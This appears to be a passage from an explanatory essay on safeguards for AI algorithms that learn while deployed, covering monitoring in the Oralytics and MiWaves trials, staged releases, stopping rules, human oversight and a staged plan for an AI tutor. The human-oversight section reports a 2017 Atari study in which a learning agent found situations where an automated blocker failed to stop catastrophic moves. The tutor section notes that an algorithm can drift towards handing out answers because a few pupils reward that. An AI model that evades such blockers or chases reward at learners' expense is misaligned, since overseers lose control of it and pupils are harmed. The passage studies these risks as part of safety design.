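The Oralytics trial needed these precautions. The algorithm's service went down twice, each time for more than 20 participants, and their phones used the stored schedules. Staff also noticed that few participants had any prompts scheduled, because another part of the system was sending out blank schedules. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares Oralytics with MiWaves, a trial of an app to help young adults use less cannabis. On the first day of MiWaves, a software error gave one participant a decision meant for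 another, and engineers fixed the error within a day. Monitoring did not detect an excessive number of prompts in either trial. It required daily work from staff, and in Oralytics, engineers spent extra time investigating alarms that were too general to show the cause.

### What the Oralytics trial found

The oral health trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 adults, each taking part for 70 days. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the algorithm had really learned when to send a prompt. It uses data from 72 participants because an engineering fault spoiled the data from the other seven.

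For each of 16 situations, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation. If the real trial's estimates looked like the simulated ones, chance could explain them. The algorithm had learned that prompts helped in the evening when people had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts didn't help in the morning when people had been brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. Its apparent finding that prompts also helped some poor brushers in the morning was probably due to chance.

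These results don't show whether Oralytics improved anyone's dental health, and Trella and colleagues left the main analysis of its effect on brushing for later.

The data did reveal a problem with timing. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,808 mornings and evenings when a participant both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. The app scheduled prompts using the brushing times people gave at the start, but many brushed at other times or changed their routine. Some prompts that seemed useless may have come too late. The simulation used to choose the algorithm could not have shown the timing problem, because it generated how long people brushed but not when.

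In a follow-up trial, the app sends a prompt with a fixed 50% chance and adapts only the timing. Gullapalli and colleagues report early results from 20 people. When participants brushed, they did so within three hours after the time the app chose in 59% of cases, and within three hours after the time they had given in 49%. The researchers plan to recruit 230 adults and compare the app with ordinary instruction in oral hygiene, according to the trial's listing on Veeva.

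### What other safeguards cost

A *staged release* gives a new version to a small group first, then to larger ones if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a bad version reaches, but a pilot of ten people has an 82% chance of missing a fault that affects one person in 50. Staging also slows updates. A release in three two-week stages would take six weeks, long enough for about 200 of Cursor's cycles, so a company that stages every version has to update much less often.

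Developers can restrict early versions to people who volunteer to test them. Volunteers have agreed to take part, but they may differ from the people who most need protection. Oralytics was meant for marginalised people at risk of dental disease, yet the trial excluded those without home Wi-Fi and those whose living situations were too erratic for regular data collection. If 2% of real users but only 0.5% of volunteers rewarded harmful replies, a group of 200 volunteers would have a 37% chance of including no one who did.

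A *stopping rule* sets out in advance what result will end an experiment. Suppose researchers compare a tutor's pupils with a control group every week for ten weeks, and stop if the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the tutor makes no difference, they have about a 19% chance of stopping. Testing at about the 1% level each week lowers that chance to 5%, but real harm may then continue longer before the trial stops. In live training, researchers also need an earlier policy to return to, because ending the updates leaves the latest policy in place.

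A human overseer can block a dangerous action before it affects anyone. Saunders and colleagues tested this on Atari games in 2017. A person watched the agent play for about four hours and blocked catastrophic moves. A program trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over. The method prevented every catastrophe when catastrophes were easy to define. When they were more complicated, it reduced their number, but the agent found situations in which the program failed to block it. The researchers concluded that the method would need an unrealistic amount of human labour in harder environments.

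Chatbots have a similar problem. At 30 seconds per message, reviewing a million messages would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. Reviewing only the messages that a program flags takes much less time, but misses any dangerous message the program doesn't flag. Human review also delays replies, which matters to a pupil waiting for a hint.

### A combined sequence for the tutor

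A developer who wants an AI tutor to learn when to give a hint, ask a guiding question or give the answer can train it first with simulated pupils, then on recorded lessons, and only then with children. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar progression for health apps, from simulations built on past data to a monitored release whose results inform the next version.

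In the simulation, the developer runs several learning algorithms on different kinds of pupil. Some pupils learn nothing from being given answers, others quit after two hints, and a few click "helpful" only when they get the answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) likewise uses several simulators fitted to old data to choose a live-learning algorithm. This stage can rule out an algorithm that learns too slowly, or that drifts towards giving answers because a few pupils reward it. Ruan and colleagues' tutor learned more slowly from real children than from simulated ones, so an algorithm that barely succeeds in simulation should not move to the next stage.

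The developer then has the tutor write the next message in 3,000 recorded lessons, and teachers read the messages. If they find no serious errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 messages in lessons like these would contain one. Off-policy evaluation can also help rule out policies that would do much worse than the human tutors, if the records cover the same kinds of action and include the tutors' reasons for them. But no pupil has responded to the new messages yet.

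The next step is a trial with 200 pupils, with the parental consent and ethics approval that a university would normally need. Half use the tutor for 20 lessons each, and the other half are a control group. At first, the tutor's policy stays fixed and teachers approve every message. If that goes well, the tutor updates once a week, choosing each kind of help between 20% and 60% of the time. Teachers can overrule it, and the trial stops if the pupils using it fall too far behind or quit too often. All 200 pupils take a test without the tutor at the end and another a month later.

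A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in test scores of 0.4 standard deviations, so it can probably rule out a large loss of learning. Detecting a difference of 0.15 would take about 700 pupils in each group. If the 2,000 lessons with the tutor pass without serious harm, the developer can be somewhat less than 95% confident that such harm occurs in fewer than about 1 in 670 lessons, because the lessons involve only 100 children.

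The scores reflect every policy the tutor used during the trial, not just the last one, so the developer should stop updating the final policy and test it on a new group of consenting pupils before releasing it more widely. The recorded lessons, including the probability of each choice the tutor made, can replace some of the guesses used to build the simulated pupils.
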